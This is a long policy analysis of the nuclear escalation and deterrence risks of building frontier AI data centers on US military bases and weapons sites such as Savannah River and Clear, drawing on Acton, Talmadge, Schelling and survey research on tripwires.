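A missile that destroyed only a data center could still start a larger war if American leaders thought it was aimed at a nearby warhead plant or warning radar. In a nuclear war, the data center would make no difference if the enemy would have struck those sites anyway. Whether it would have done so depends on the site and the kind of attack.

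### Which host sites are probably targets

Neither Russia nor China has published a list of its targets in the United States. Even the US government, whose officials debate nuclear targeting fairly openly, has made very little public about its strike plans, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Planning for the Unthinkable*. The National Archives took more than half a century to release a detailed US target list from the late 1950s, which covered airfields, industry and city populations, according to Forces News' *U.S. Cold War Nuclear Target Lists Declassified for First Time*.

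American planners have had to guess what an attack on their country would look like. For decades the military kept a hypothetical Russian strike plan, the Red Integrated Strategic Offensive Plan (RISOP), and used it to improve its own plans against Russia. Kristensen's *The RISOP is Dead* reports that the military later canceled the exercise.

In 1987, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) made a separate estimate of the effects of a Soviet nuclear attack. Its study, *Nuclear Attack Planning Base*, usually called NAPB-90, gives the damage from blast, fire and radiation county by county. FEMA expected one in three American civilians to die, according to *Civil Defense Home Shelters*, a study of fallout shelters. When FEMA released NAPB-90 in 2005, it described the study's value as only "academic and historical."

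The county results are a rough guide to the host sites. Heavy fallout in Aiken County, South Carolina, could come from a warhead meant for Savannah River or for the Army base outside Augusta. The study is also nearly 40 years old. In 1987 Savannah River was still making plutonium as well as tritium, and Portsmouth was enriching uranium for the government, so a Soviet planner had good reason to strike both. Portsmouth is now a much less valuable nuclear target.

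More recently, David Teter, a former adviser to US Strategic Command on targeting and weapon effects, compiled several possible Russian target lists under the name OPEN-RISOP. One scenario, which Teter designed for maximum collateral damage, kills 104 million Americans, according to *Maximum collateral damage attack on the US by Russia*, a forum post about the results. Any list on that scale would almost certainly include Savannah River, the Y-12 plant at Oak Ridge and the warning radar at Clear. But Teter's lists reflect the judgment of an experienced American, and Russian planners may choose different targets.

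Older war-plan studies support the same conclusion. In 2001 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, modeled a US attack on Russia's nuclear forces. The modeled targets included Russia's warhead design and production complex as well as missile silos and submarine bases. If Russian planners think as American planners do, they will have put US warhead plants on their own target list.

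The table infers the likely targets from what each site does. No public document confirms that a foreign government has chosen any of them.

| Host site | Why a nuclear attacker might strike it without a data center | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Clear, Alaska | Radar that would track the rest of the attack | Very likely in a large first strike |
| Savannah River | Only plant that loads tritium for warheads | Likely in a large attack, doubtful in a small one |
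| Oak Ridge (data center proposals turned down for now) | Uranium warhead parts at Y-12 | Likely in a large attack, doubtful in a small one |
| Edwards and Arnold (offered by the Air Force); Lewis-McChord (offered by the Army) | Testing and transport for the nuclear forces | Fairly likely in a large attack on military bases |
| Idaho | Work on naval reactor fuel | Possible in a large attack |
| Fort Bliss and Dugway | Conventional forces; chemical and biological defense tests | Possible in a large attack on military bases |
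| Portsmouth and Paducah | Little current weapons work | Doubtful now, much likelier in 1987 |

### The argument that a data center adds nothing

In an all-out nuclear war, an enemy would strike Savannah River because of its tritium plant, so a data center there would not make the war or the strike more likely. The site would also add little risk for the data center's owner, since an all-out attack would probably destroy a campus elsewhere or cut off its power.

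For a war on that scale, the argument is sound. It is weaker for a limited nuclear war, because destroying a tritium plant would weaken the US arsenal only over years. Tritium decays by about 5.5 percent a year, so losing the plant would not immediately affect the warheads already on missiles and submarines. A planner who had few warheads to spare, or who hoped to avoid a full American reply, might well leave Savannah River alone. If that planner also wanted to stop American AI, the data center could lead them to strike the site anyway.

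Portsmouth and Dugway have much less that a nuclear attacker would want to destroy, so the compute itself could become the main reason to strike them. The federal land has little to do with this, because an 8-gigawatt OpenAI campus would be just as attractive a target on private farmland, where SB Energy plans to put most of it.

The argument that data centers add no escalation risk at sites already on nuclear target lists fails most clearly for non-nuclear attacks. Hendrycks and colleagues, who proposed MAIM, expect rivals to sabotage data centers or strike them with conventional weapons while avoiding nuclear war. Such an attacker would deliberately spare the weapons plant or radar next door, but American leaders would have to recognize that intent, perhaps within minutes.

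### How leaders could misread a limited strike

*Escalation Through Entanglement* (2018), by James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment, examined the satellites, radars and communications that serve both nuclear and conventional forces. In a conventional war, China or Russia would have strong incentives to attack such American early-warning systems, and even a few strikes could weaken the United States' ability to detect an incoming nuclear attack.

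Acton describes three ways such strikes could lead to nuclear war. Under "misinterpreted warning," the victim mistakes a conventional strike on its warning system for the start of a nuclear attack. Under "crisis instability," the victim fears that it will lose its nuclear forces unless it uses them first. Under the "damage-limitation window," a government plans to destroy an enemy's nuclear weapons before they are launched. Those plans depend on the same satellites and communications, so a government that thought it was about to lose these systems might act while it still could. Acton later added that the United States could not disarm Russia or China. The danger remains because leaders plan for such an operation and may not realize that it would fail.

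In Ploughshares' *Why the Next Shooting War Could Go Nuclear*, Acton describes a case in which Russia attacks American warning satellites only to help its conventional missiles get past defenses in Europe. To Americans, the attack would look "like Russia is preparing for nuclear war."

Acton's argument applies to a warning system near a commercial data center, but not directly to the data center, which is not part of any warning system. An attack on the data center becomes dangerous in Acton's sense if the United States believes the warning system was the target, or if the attack disables that system by accident. American officials would have to make mistakes at several points for that to end in nuclear use.

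US forces would first have to notice the attack. A conventional strike on the continental United States would most likely use cruise missiles launched from submarines or bombers, because neither Russia nor China is known to have deployed conventional missiles of intercontinental range. Cruise missiles fly low, and the radars that watch for ballistic missiles could easily miss them, so the first sign of an attack might be the explosion. If an aircraft or air defense radar did spot the missile, its crew could not tell whether the warhead was nuclear. Russia, for example, arms its Kh-101 cruise missile with a conventional warhead and the nearly identical Kh-102 with a nuclear one.

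If a data center is two miles from a radar, a defender cannot tell which one an incoming missile is aimed at until its last seconds. The target is easier to identify after impact, since modern cruise missiles usually hit within about ten meters of their aim point. Sabotage may leave less evidence. If somebody blows up a substation that serves both the data center and the base, investigators cannot tell from the damage alone which one the saboteur wanted to stop.

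Officials who knew that the data center was the target would still have to guess the attacker's intent. The attacker might want to delay a training run, or might be testing defenses before a larger attack. Some Russian writing would make the worse explanation more plausible. Exovera (2025) studied Russian military thinking about civilian targets and found a 2001 article by Vitalii Tsygichko, who argued that destroying "critically important targets" such as dams, chemical plants and nuclear power plants could stop a war. An American analyst who knew that literature might well suspect that a missile landing near nuclear materials was part of such a plan.

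If American leaders believed that China had attacked the US nuclear arsenal, they would probably respond with heavy conventional strikes on Chinese launchers, radars and command posts. Those strikes could make the conflict much worse. The political scientist Caitlin Talmadge has studied how Chinese leaders might interpret them.

Talmadge (2017, *Would China Go Nuclear?*) argued that a conventional war could threaten China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, and that wartime pessimism would make the threat look worse than it was. Chinese leaders could reasonably fear that the United States was trying to destroy their nuclear forces with conventional weapons or preparing to do so with nuclear ones. They might then see limited nuclear use as their least bad option. In an essay reprinted as Majalla's *Beijing’s Nuclear Option*, Talmadge attributed this risk to the US habit of striking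 deep into enemy territory to destroy key military assets quickly.

The country that attacked the data center might be the one to use a nuclear weapon. If China struck an American data center at a weapons site, the United States might mistake this for an attack on its warhead supply and bomb the Chinese mainland. China might then conclude that its own arsenal was the next target. This would be inadvertent escalation, with each government reacting to a threat the other had not intended. It could begin with a conventional strike that did not damage the tritium plant.

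### Savannah River

After an explosion at Savannah River, the government would have time to act cautiously. Site staff could soon check the tritium plant and report whether it was intact. Even if it were badly damaged, the president would have no military reason to hurry, because the arsenal would weaken over years. Acton's three mechanisms all depend on a government feeling rushed, and losing the tritium plant would create very little of that pressure.

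The larger danger at a nuclear weapons site is that officials would respond to a strike more harshly than they would if it hit a commercial campus. A president could treat a strike on an OpenAI building in Ohio as an attack on a company. A strike inside a nuclear weapons site would, geographically, be an attack on the nuclear weapons complex, whatever the attacker intended, and the president would have trouble justifying a mild response to Congress or the public. That could set off the sequence Talmadge fears, but over days instead of minutes, which leaves the two governments time to talk.

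If the data center were two or three miles from the tritium plant, a saboteur's fire or a stray missile could cause alarm at the plant. At a dozen miles, officials could more easily believe that the attacker had deliberately targeted the data center. The NNSA and Amentum, which are still negotiating a lease, could reduce the chance of an attack on the data center being mistaken for one on the plant by choosing a distant plot with its own power lines.

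### The radars at Clear

Commanders would have far less time at Clear. If its warning radar went offline during a war with Russia or China, they would have to decide within minutes whether someone had blinded it to hide a nuclear launch.

At present, an enemy fighting a purely conventional war has little reason to attack Clear. Acton (2019), in *For Better or for Worse*, judged that only one American early-warning radar, at Fylingdales in Britain, was likely to matter much in defending against conventional ballistic missiles. Longer-range conventional missiles could change that by making other warning radars useful for conventional defense. Until then, the natural explanation for a missile strike on Clear would be preparation for nuclear war.

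With a frontier data center at Clear, some officers would hesitate to assume that a strike there was the start of a nuclear attack, because the enemy might only have been targeting the computers. But a strike near the radar would also become more likely, because enemies would have a new reason to attack the site. Suppose that in some crisis the chance of a strike on Clear is 1 in 1,000 without a data center, always aimed at the radar, and that a data center adds a 4 in 1,000 chance of a strike on the compute. Any given strike would then have only a one in five chance of being the opening of a nuclear attack, but American officers would have to decide how to respond five times as often.

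The Air Force can largely avoid this problem by steering developers to Eielson or Elmendorf-Richardson, which are also military targets but have no missile-warning radar on base. If developers want only one or two of the Alaskan parcels, the Air Force would give up little by keeping data centers away from Clear.

### What the United States has threatened

American policy on these attacks has become vaguer over time. In the Department of Defense's *2018 Nuclear Posture Review*, the first Trump administration wrote that the United States would consider using nuclear weapons only in "extreme circumstances," which could include "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks." Its examples were attacks on civilian populations or infrastructure, and attacks on nuclear forces, their command and control, or "warning and attack assessment capabilities."

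A conventional attack on the radar at Clear would fit that wording exactly. Warhead plants were not among the examples, but the administration wrote that the list was incomplete, so an attack on Savannah River could have qualified. An attack on a very large data center on any kind of land could also have qualified, as an attack on civilian infrastructure. The administration warned that Russia in particular might attack American nuclear command and control, and said the president needed a range of limited nuclear options to respond.

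Officials presented this as a clarification of old policy. Deputy Defense Secretary Patrick Shanahan called it "stabilizing" and predicted it would lower the risk of nuclear use by anyone, according to *US May Consider Nuclear Response to 'Extreme' Non-Nuclear Attack* (2018). Acton agreed that a public statement could make rivals more careful around warning systems, but he considered this threat disproportionate and thought rivals might dismiss it as bluster.

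The Biden administration dropped the examples in the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review*, which says that nuclear weapons also deter "a narrow range of other high consequence, strategic-level attacks" and that the bar for using them is very high. The administration considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, but rejected the idea because rivals' non-nuclear weapons could do strategic damage. An official named Johnson said the department had deliberately not defined the attacks or given examples, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Officials Explain Biden's Shift on Nuclear Policy*.

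This vagueness is meant to keep an enemy from attacking right up to a known limit, but it also leaves the enemy unable to tell whether cutting power to a radar while sabotaging a data center would cross the line. Under the 2018 wording, an enemy at least had warning to stay away from Clear.

The second Trump administration has not replaced that language with a formal review. The Pentagon is carrying out a less formal "nuclear strategy review" under Elbridge Colby, the undersecretary for policy, according to the Arms Control Association's *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026). Colby told a conference in August that he wanted "credible, rational nuclear options" for regional crises that did not threaten American survival. Press reports that week said the review would also put less emphasis on damage limitation, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. to Embrace Limited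 Nuclear War in New Guidance* (2026). Klippenstein's *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (2026) quotes written testimony in which Colby confirmed that the Pentagon was giving the president more options for a "nuclear contingency."

These changes could have opposite effects on escalation risk. If American leaders stopped planning to destroy an enemy's arsenal before launch, they would have less reason to fear losing the chance to do so, and Acton's damage-limitation window would matter less. But more low-yield weapons would give a president who had misread a strike a nuclear response that seemed proportionate. Senators Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley made a similar objection on November 24, warning that leaders may see such weapons as "more 'usable'" (Wilkins 2026, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of "Tactical" Nuclear Weapons*). Admiral Richard Correll, who heads Strategic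 Command, argues that the options would make enemies less willing to use nuclear weapons. Neither Correll nor Colby is known to have said how the United States would answer a conventional attack on a warning radar or a warhead plant.

### What could prevent a misreading

The risk that co-location adds can be written as a product:

added risk = chance of a strike × extra chance of misreading it × chance that the misreading leads to nuclear use

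Suppose there is a 1 in 100 chance of a missile strike on the data center during its lease, that American leaders would misread the strike 20 percent of the time at a nuclear site and 2 percent of the time at a private campus, and that one misreading in 20 ends in nuclear use. Choosing the nuclear site then adds a risk of nuclear use of 0.01 × 0.18 × 0.05, or about 1 in 11,000, where 0.18 is the difference between the two misreading rates. These numbers are only illustrations, and the formula assumes that the location does not change the chance of a strike. Halving any one term halves the result, so the added risk depends heavily on leaders' caution.

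Sceptics have good reasons to set the last two terms low. If the data center were several miles from the nuclear facility and the missile were accurate, the intended target would usually be obvious within the hour. The Department of Defense wrote in 2022 that the United States has "survivable and redundant sensors," does not rely on launching its missiles while under attack, and would have time to deliberate in the most plausible scenarios. If the radar at Clear stopped working, satellites and other radars could still show whether missiles were on the way. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, so a president who waited would learn whether a nuclear attack was coming.

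Acton is less confident about the sensors because cost-cutting since the Cold War has left fewer spares in the American system. Among the host sites, this disagreement matters most for Clear. Outsiders cannot settle it because it is secret how much coverage would survive the loss of one radar.

Dennis Blair, a former commander of US forces in the Pacific, has put the odds of a nuclear exchange with China at "somewhere between nil and zero." Replying to Talmadge in Arcanum's *Would China Go Nuclear?* (2018), he argued that both countries have a very high threshold for nuclear use and that she was wrong to assume the United States would open a war with a full-scale assault. In a 2021 Atlantic Council brief, Matthew Kroenig and Mark Massa also question whether mixing nuclear and conventional systems is as destabilizing as many scholars believe.

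History gives them some support. Nuclear and conventional systems stood side by side in the Cold War, as Peczeli and Bahney (2021) point out in a paper for Strategic Command, and no nuclear war followed. But the superpowers never fought each other directly on a large scale, so the arrangement went untested. The war in Ukraine offers a closer test. In May 2024 Ukrainian drones attacked two Russian missile-warning radar sites, and in June 2025 drones launched from trucks damaged or destroyed nuclear-capable bombers at Russian air bases. Russia did not use nuclear weapons, but it knew that Ukraine had none and so had little reason to fear that a nuclear strike would follow. An American president could not be as confident of that after a similar attack by Russia or China.

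Three Russian specialists, Arbatov, Dvorkin and Topychkanov, argue in *Entanglement* that politicians and officers underrate the danger because they assume escalation is always deliberate. An officer who believes that will look for a plan behind an accident. Acton, Li and Zhao (2018) recommend starting with the easiest remedy, teaching governments and militaries that the problem exists. For the data centers, that could mean teaching the officers who interpret an attack which campuses are near a radar or weapons plant, and why an enemy might want to hit those campuses.

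Messages between the two governments would help most. An attacker could announce that it had struck only the computers and planned no further attacks, and the United States could check the claim against what it saw. The Pentagon admitted in 2022 that it had made little progress on crisis communication with China, though it had plenty of experience with Russia. An attacker could send such a message after an open missile strike, but not after covert sabotage, the more likely way to attack a data center, because a government that wants to deny an attack cannot explain its purpose.

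## Co-location as a deliberate tripwire

A president would be under pressure to respond harshly to a strike inside a nuclear weapons site. If China or Russia expected heavy retaliation for hitting a data center at Savannah River, it might decide not to attack. A government that put compute on bases and weapons sites to deter attacks in this way would be using its own military as a tripwire.

A rival that feels threatened by an American AI project might consider wrecking its campus. If the campus is on private land, the rival can hope for a limited response, such as sanctions or sabotage in return. A cautious rival would hold back from attacking a campus on a military base, because the president might want to respond calmly and be unable to. On this view, the risk that the Americans would misread an attack is useful, provided that the rival worries about it beforehand and the Americans never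 actually misread one.

### Schelling on commitment and chance

Thomas Schelling, an American economist who later won a Nobel Prize, developed the theory behind this argument during the Cold War. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), he asked how the United States could convince the Soviet Union that it would fight for distant places. Leaders can break a promise much more easily than they can abandon their own soldiers, so stationing troops in an invader's path makes it harder for a government to back down, which makes its threat to fight more believable. Schelling's example was the West Berlin garrison of about 12,000 Allied soldiers, 7,000 of them American. "Bluntly, they can die," he wrote, and he thought their deaths would force the United States to keep fighting.

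In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), Schelling described "the threat that leaves something to chance." A leader who promises to start a nuclear war over a small attack is hard to believe, because keeping the promise would be close to suicide. A warning that the crisis may get out of hand is more believable, since that could happen against everyone's wishes. Schelling compared this to two people roped together at the edge of a cliff. One can frighten the other by stepping closer to the edge, where either might slip, without deciding to jump.

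A tripwire at Savannah River would rely mainly on commitment, because the president would have days to decide and would face loud demands to act. One at Clear would rely more on chance, because the United States would not need to threaten nuclear war over computers if China feared that American officers might mistake an attack on the data center for an attempt to blind the warning radar.

### Tripwires in Berlin and Korea

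In *The Truth About Tripwires* (2021), political scientists Dan Reiter and Paul Poast doubt that small garrisons deter anyone. They point out that Soviet and East German archives contain no plan to invade West Berlin, even as a contingency. The communist leaders worried about migrants leaving for the West, the East German economy and diplomatic recognition. If nobody intended to attack, the garrison cannot have prevented an attack. This evidence is weaker than it appears, however, because leaders seldom plan for something they already consider too dangerous.

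Korea is a better test, because the number of American troops there fell sharply in a few months. In March 1949 the North Korean leader, Kim Il Sung, asked Joseph Stalin to support an invasion of the South. Stalin first asked how many American troops were there. Kim said there were up to 20,000, alongside a South Korean army of about 60,000, and Stalin refused. By September, after a large withdrawal, North Korea estimated that between 500 and 2,400 Americans remained. American officials called the remaining force a "trip-wire." Stalin approved the invasion in April 1950, insisting that it be over before the Americans could react, and it began on June 25.

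The United States intervened, as tripwire theory predicts, and had ground troops fighting in Korea by early July, but Stalin had not expected it to act in time. Reiter and Poast conclude that larger forces deter better because they make a quick victory less likely, which is deterrence by denial. They concede that the withdrawal may have been neither necessary nor sufficient for the invasion. A rival explanation is that Secretary of State Dean Acheson encouraged Stalin in January 1950 by appearing to leave South Korea outside the line the United States would defend. Reiter and Poast reply that Soviet and Chinese officials privately dismissed Acheson's speech as a "smokescreen."

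In *Conventional Tripwire Deterrence*, a 2018 University of Chicago dissertation, Slack disagrees, arguing that because of nationalism, even a small force commits the country that sends it.

The Korean case is a discouraging precedent for protecting data centers this way. Stalin needed days or weeks to conquer the South, and he worried about reinforcements. An attack on a data center could be over in minutes, and reinforcements could not restore the months of training the developer had lost. The attacker would have what it wanted before the United States decided how to respond, so deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of punishment.

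### How Americans react when their troops are at risk

Schelling assumed that Americans would demand a strong response if their soldiers died. The political scientists Paul Musgrave and Steven Ward have tested parts of that assumption with surveys, and described their early results in Good Authority's *How do we know if U.S. troops in South Korea* (2018). They recruited 1,200 people online and showed them five pairs of scenarios in which one country attacked another, randomly varying 15 details. This design, called a conjoint experiment, lets researchers estimate how much each detail changes support for American intervention.

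| Detail in the scenario | Compared with | Change in support, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Tens of thousands of US troops in the victim country | No troops | About +3 |
| A few thousand US troops there | No troops | About +3 |
| Alliance treaty with the victim | No treaty | About +5 |
| Even odds of success | Almost certain success | About −6 |
| Probable failure | Almost certain success | About −15 |
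| Several thousand expected US casualties | Several hundred | About −8 |
| More than 10,000 expected US casualties | Several hundred | About −17 |

Fear of a costly or losing war reduced support far more than the presence of troops increased it. But no American soldiers had died in these scenarios, so the experiment tested only the effect of having troops nearby. Musgrave and Ward's *Testing Tripwire Theory Using Survey Experiments* (2021) describes two experiments about attacks on American troops overseas. The attacks raised support for escalation "only modestly," and the answers fitted a wish for revenge better than concern for the country's reputation.

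A survey about China, taken while Joe Biden was president and reposted by Vandenbroeck, supports the same conclusion. Of the half of respondents who read that sailors had died in an attack, 57 percent favored striking Chinese ships and aircraft in return, compared with 51 percent of those who read that no sailors had died. The six-point gap is small given the three-point margin of error. For a data center, the 51 percent may matter more, because it shows that many Americans would support a counterstrike even if nobody had died.

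Past attacks also suggest that a president can decline to escalate. The United States eventually withdrew its troops from Beirut and Mogadishu after deadly attacks there in 1983 and 1993. In October 1941, German submarines attacked two American destroyers and killed 126 people, but President Franklin Roosevelt ordered no retaliation. Reiter and Poast add that naval recruitment fell by 15 percent.

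Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019) found stronger reactions. In *Coercion and Provocation*, they report strong evidence that hostile acts can make people more determined to fight, partly out of honor and a desire for vengeance. Together, the studies support a weaker version of Schelling's claim. Attacks on troops do make Americans angrier, but a president who wants to avoid war usually still can.

### From soldiers to buildings

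A data center has few staff, and a precise strike on one several miles from the barracks might kill no soldiers. Such an attack would not trigger Schelling's tripwire, even on a base. The public would be reacting to the destruction of expensive property and to the name of the site.

Research on cyberattacks gives some idea of how people weigh property against lives. *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace* (Leal and Musgrave, 2023) used a conjoint experiment and found that Americans prefer to answer a cyberattack with a cyberattack, but support harsher retaliation as the damage and deaths mount. According to Inkstick Media's *Ladder Theory*, respondents wanted about the same retaliation for billions of dollars in damage as for several deaths. Whether the attackers had hit a business, a hospital or the military mattered less.

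That last result weakens the case for using bases as tripwires. A gigawatt campus costs tens of billions of dollars, so its destruction would probably provoke a strong reaction wherever it was built. If Americans care more about the damage than about the kind of target, putting the campus on a base would add little to that reaction. But an attack at a warhead plant might alarm them more than one on an ordinary military target, and a president may weigh a threat to the arsenal more heavily than the public does.

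Allies doubted that the United States would risk its own cities for theirs, and Schelling's garrison in Berlin also made that promise more convincing. The strategist Glenn Snyder wrote in 1961 that the point of a tripwire was to involve distant nuclear powers by "something stronger than a treaty contract." That problem does not exist in Ohio or South Carolina. A missile that hits an American campus involves the United States on any parcel of land, so a base would add a second tripwire to the one at the national border. Vogt and Kollars, in the Modern War Institute's *Data Center Warfare*, expect American and Chinese data centers at home to be fairly safe from "all but the most aggressive strategic attacks."

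Covert attacks pose a different difficulty, because the United States may not know whom to punish. In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, an experiment with 2,025 American respondents, people supported retaliation less when they were less certain who was responsible, although they gave rival countries the benefit of the doubt less often than they gave it to allies. *Responding to Uncertainty* cites a 2019 study by Kreps and Schneider, which found that Americans were less likely to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. Putting a data center on government land therefore does little to deter a rival that expects to escape blame.

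Co-location could make the most difference to attacks between these extremes, such as a cyber intrusion that American officials can trace but would normally answer quietly. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* says that if an intrusion seemed to touch the systems used to look after nuclear weapons, officials might treat it as a major provocation and retaliate without their usual caution, so rivals would have to expect a stronger response. CSIS adds that as laboratory systems become harder to penetrate, attackers have more reason to look for easier targets elsewhere, so some of the protection would come from attacks shifting to other companies.

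### The break-even calculation

A tripwire is worth having only if it prevents more danger than it creates. Let *a* be the chance in a given year that somebody attacks the data center, and *e* the chance that such an attack escalates to nuclear war. The yearly risk of nuclear war from attacks on the data center is then:

yearly risk = a × e

Co-location is supposed to lower *a* by frightening rivals, and it does so by making a dangerous response more likely, which raises *e*. With subscript 1 for private land and 2 for a base, the total risk falls only if:

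a₂ ÷ a₁ < e₁ ÷ e₂

The chance of an attack must therefore shrink by a larger factor than the chance of escalation grows. As a hypothetical example, suppose a campus on private land has a 1 percent chance of attack each year, and an attack has a 5 percent chance of ending in nuclear war. The yearly risk of nuclear war is 0.01 × 0.05, or 1 in 2,000. If moving the campus to a base doubles the chance of escalation to 10 percent, the chance of attack must fall below 0.5 percent to reduce the yearly risk. At 0.3 percent, the risk would be about 1 in 3,300. At 0.8 percent, it would be 1 in 1,250, worse than on private land.

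| Chance of escalation on a base, if it is 5% on private land | Attacks must become rarer by more than |
|---|---|
| 6% | 17% |
| 10% | 50% |
| 15% | 67% |
| 25% | 80% |

Supporters of a tripwire can reasonably reply that a rival also fears conventional retaliation, and that placing a data center on a base could make heavy conventional retaliation much more likely while raising *e* only slightly. Attacks might then become 30 or 40 percent rarer while *e* rose from 5 to 6 percent, and the total risk would fall. The result depends on whether the United States could retaliate heavily with conventional weapons without frightening the other side into using nuclear ones.

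A tripwire also changes only some rivals' decisions. Suppose that a rival would lose 100 units of whatever it values under heavy retaliation, and that moving the campus to a base raises the chance of such retaliation from 30 to 60 percent. The rival's expected loss from an attack rises from 30 to 60 units, so the move deters only rivals that would gain between 30 and 60 units by attacking. Those with less to gain would have stayed away anyway, and those with more would still attack. A rival that feared an American superintelligence as much as MAIM assumes would gain enormously from stopping the project, so it is among the hardest to deter.

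Co-location may not deter terrorists at all. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI* argues that powerful nations can deter one another but that nonstate actors "cannot be subject to robust deterrence."

Covert sabotage makes break-even harder to reach. A saboteur who expects to remain anonymous will be as willing to cut a power line on a base as off one, so *a* hardly falls. But American officials may suspect an attack on the base itself, so *e* rises. If *a* stays at 2 percent a year while *e* goes from 0.5 percent to 1.5 percent, the risk from sabotage triples, and a fall in missile strikes would have to offset the increase.

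A data center's developer mainly wants to avoid an attack, so it gains from any fall in *a*, even if *e* rises by more. Everyone else bears most of the extra risk of nuclear war. A president considering a tripwire should therefore give little weight to the developer's enthusiasm for it.

### Would a rival believe it?

A Chinese planner might doubt that an American president would fight a major war over a company's computers just because the Air Force owned the land. The president could tell the public that the enemy had hit only a commercial building and that the soldiers nearby were safe. Reiter and Poast cite surveys in which presidential rhetoric greatly reduced the political damage from backing down. A believer in tripwires would answer, following Schelling, that even a one in ten chance of the conflict getting out of control might deter the planner.

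But that answer gives the government a reason to preserve confusion. Precautions against misreading, such as a distant plot with its own power lines, would also reassure a rival that it could hit the data center safely. A government that wanted a strong tripwire would have to skip some of these precautions, leaving it fewer ways to stop a crisis if the tripwire failed.

### War over the base itself

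Some enemies want to attack the base for its own sake, which would put the data center in danger. For example, Roosevelt kept the Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii in 1940 partly to discourage Japanese expansion, but Japan attacked it there in December 1941, hoping to cripple it before the United States could resist. Japan did this even though the fleet was much stronger than any tripwire and retaliation was nearly certain.

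Iran's strikes on American bases in the Gulf show that a base does little to deter an enemy that is already at war. Small Wars Journal (2026) reports that on April 3, 2026, an Iranian general published a video showing satellite images of OpenAI's $30 billion campus in Abu Dhabi and threatened to strike it if President Trump carried out his threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants. A valuable campus can thus give an enemy leverage as easily as it can commit its owner to defend it.

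This objection is weaker for bases on the American mainland. An enemy able to hit Fort Bliss could also hit a private campus, and data centers are themselves becoming targets. CSIS reports that an outlet linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard published a list of 29 technology sites it planned to strike. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall 2026) describes attacks on data centers in Russia, Ukraine and the Gulf.

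### Recklessness and imitation

If a tripwire did protect American compute, it could make developers less careful. An American laboratory that no longer felt the fear of sabotage on which MAIM relies could train more dangerous systems with fewer precautions, and the government would have less reason to negotiate limits with China. However, a tripwire would not stop foreign spies from stealing model weights or covertly spoiling a training run, and the laboratory would still fear accidents and lawsuits. Critics who think no rival would believe the threat should also not expect it to make developers much bolder.

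Other countries could easily copy the arrangement. If China built its largest training centers beside missile bases or warhead factories, American leaders who wanted to delay a dangerous Chinese project would face the same risk of nuclear escalation that they had tried to impose on China. Mutual sabotage under MAIM would become more dangerous for both countries, and inspections would be harder to arrange because both would have more secrets near their compute.

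If the United States openly put commercial computing beside warhead plants for protection, it would also have trouble objecting when other countries used a similar tactic. It made such an objection in August 2022, when Secretary of State Antony Blinken accused Russia of using the occupied Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant in Ukraine as a shield for its artillery.

A defender of the tripwire might reply that China will choose its sites regardless of what Americans do. If both countries' projects were safe from attack, both might also feel less pressure to strike first. But if either government thought the other was close to superintelligence, it would have lost its less dangerous ways to intervene and might turn to a more dangerous one.

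### Nobody is known to have proposed it

No public government document proposes putting data centers on bases or weapons sites so that an attack would trigger retaliation, and no American strategist is known to have recommended it. The Army's November 2026 solicitation, as Wilkins quotes it, uses the language of a commercial property offer, inviting "competitive proposals from private, public and/or not-for-profit entities" for power plants and data centers. NNSA's heading "Peace Through Atomic Strength" comes closest to hinting at the idea, but it introduced a description of land parcels.

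Officials at Arnold Air Force Base told bidders that they would try to "move the fence" so that the tenant's workers could reach the site without passing through base security, according to the base's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Frequently Asked Questions*. This plan is close to the opposite of a tripwire, because a government that wanted an attack on the computers to look like an attack on the Air Force would keep them inside the fence.

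Officials could privately intend co-location as a tripwire, but keeping that secret would defeat the purpose, because a tripwire deters only rivals who know about it. The lack of any public warning is therefore stronger evidence against such an intent than silence on a military subject usually is.

Several analysts have suggested other ways to deter attacks on compute. Emily Harding of CSIS wants the government to declare that it will treat an attack on the assets of critical American companies as an attack on the United States, and to answer the first one with "decisive force." She would leave the list of companies vague. The policy would cover a campus in Ohio as well as one at Fort Bliss, and would not entangle data centers with nuclear weapons. A declaration is easier to abandon than a garrison, though a president who ignored his or her own public declaration would lose some credibility.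 FPRI's *Data Centers at Risk* (2025) also urges the government to treat data centers as national defense assets, wherever they are.

Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns of something close to a tripwire. If too much American compute were concentrated abroad, the United States might have to take on new commitments to defend it. Foreign investment in American campuses could also give other countries a stake in their safety, though a weaker one, since a strike on the Ohio project would also harm Japanese investors.

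A future administration could still describe data centers on bases as a deterrent, even if officials originally leased the land for its power lines and acreage. The Air Force similarly chose the thinly populated Upper Midwest for missile silos largely for practical reasons, including its distance from submarines off the coasts. The "nuclear sponge," the idea that the silos would draw Soviet warheads away from cities, became a popular justification afterward (The Intercept, 2026).

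## What base fences, air defenses and cyber units protect

A rival that did not fear American retaliation might still leave a data center alone if it expected the attack to fail. Military bases seem well suited to deter attacks this way because they have guards, controlled airspace and cyber defense specialists, but commanders maintain these protections for the government's own work, and a company that leases land on a base gets only some of them. How much protection it gets depends on where the fence runs, which facilities the services may defend against drones, and whose data is on the computers.

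### Fences and guards

The parcels on offer at Edwards lie inside the base's perimeter, and the U.S. Air Force told developers they would have the security of "military-patrolled federal property." In the same announcement it offered, as it had at Arnold Air Force Base, to try to move the fence so that workers could bypass base security. A tenant can't have the full benefit of both, because the military gate checks inside the fence also cause delays. Military police can still patrol a site outside the fence, since it is on federal land, but the tenant has to hire its own guards to control who comes in.

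Where moving the fence isn't feasible, the tenant's workers will have to meet the base's security requirements. The Edwards parcels are along the edge of the base, so the fence there should be fairly easy to move. Moving it could be harder at a small station like Clear. Most Air Force tenants would probably have their own fence and guards, much like the owner of a private campus.

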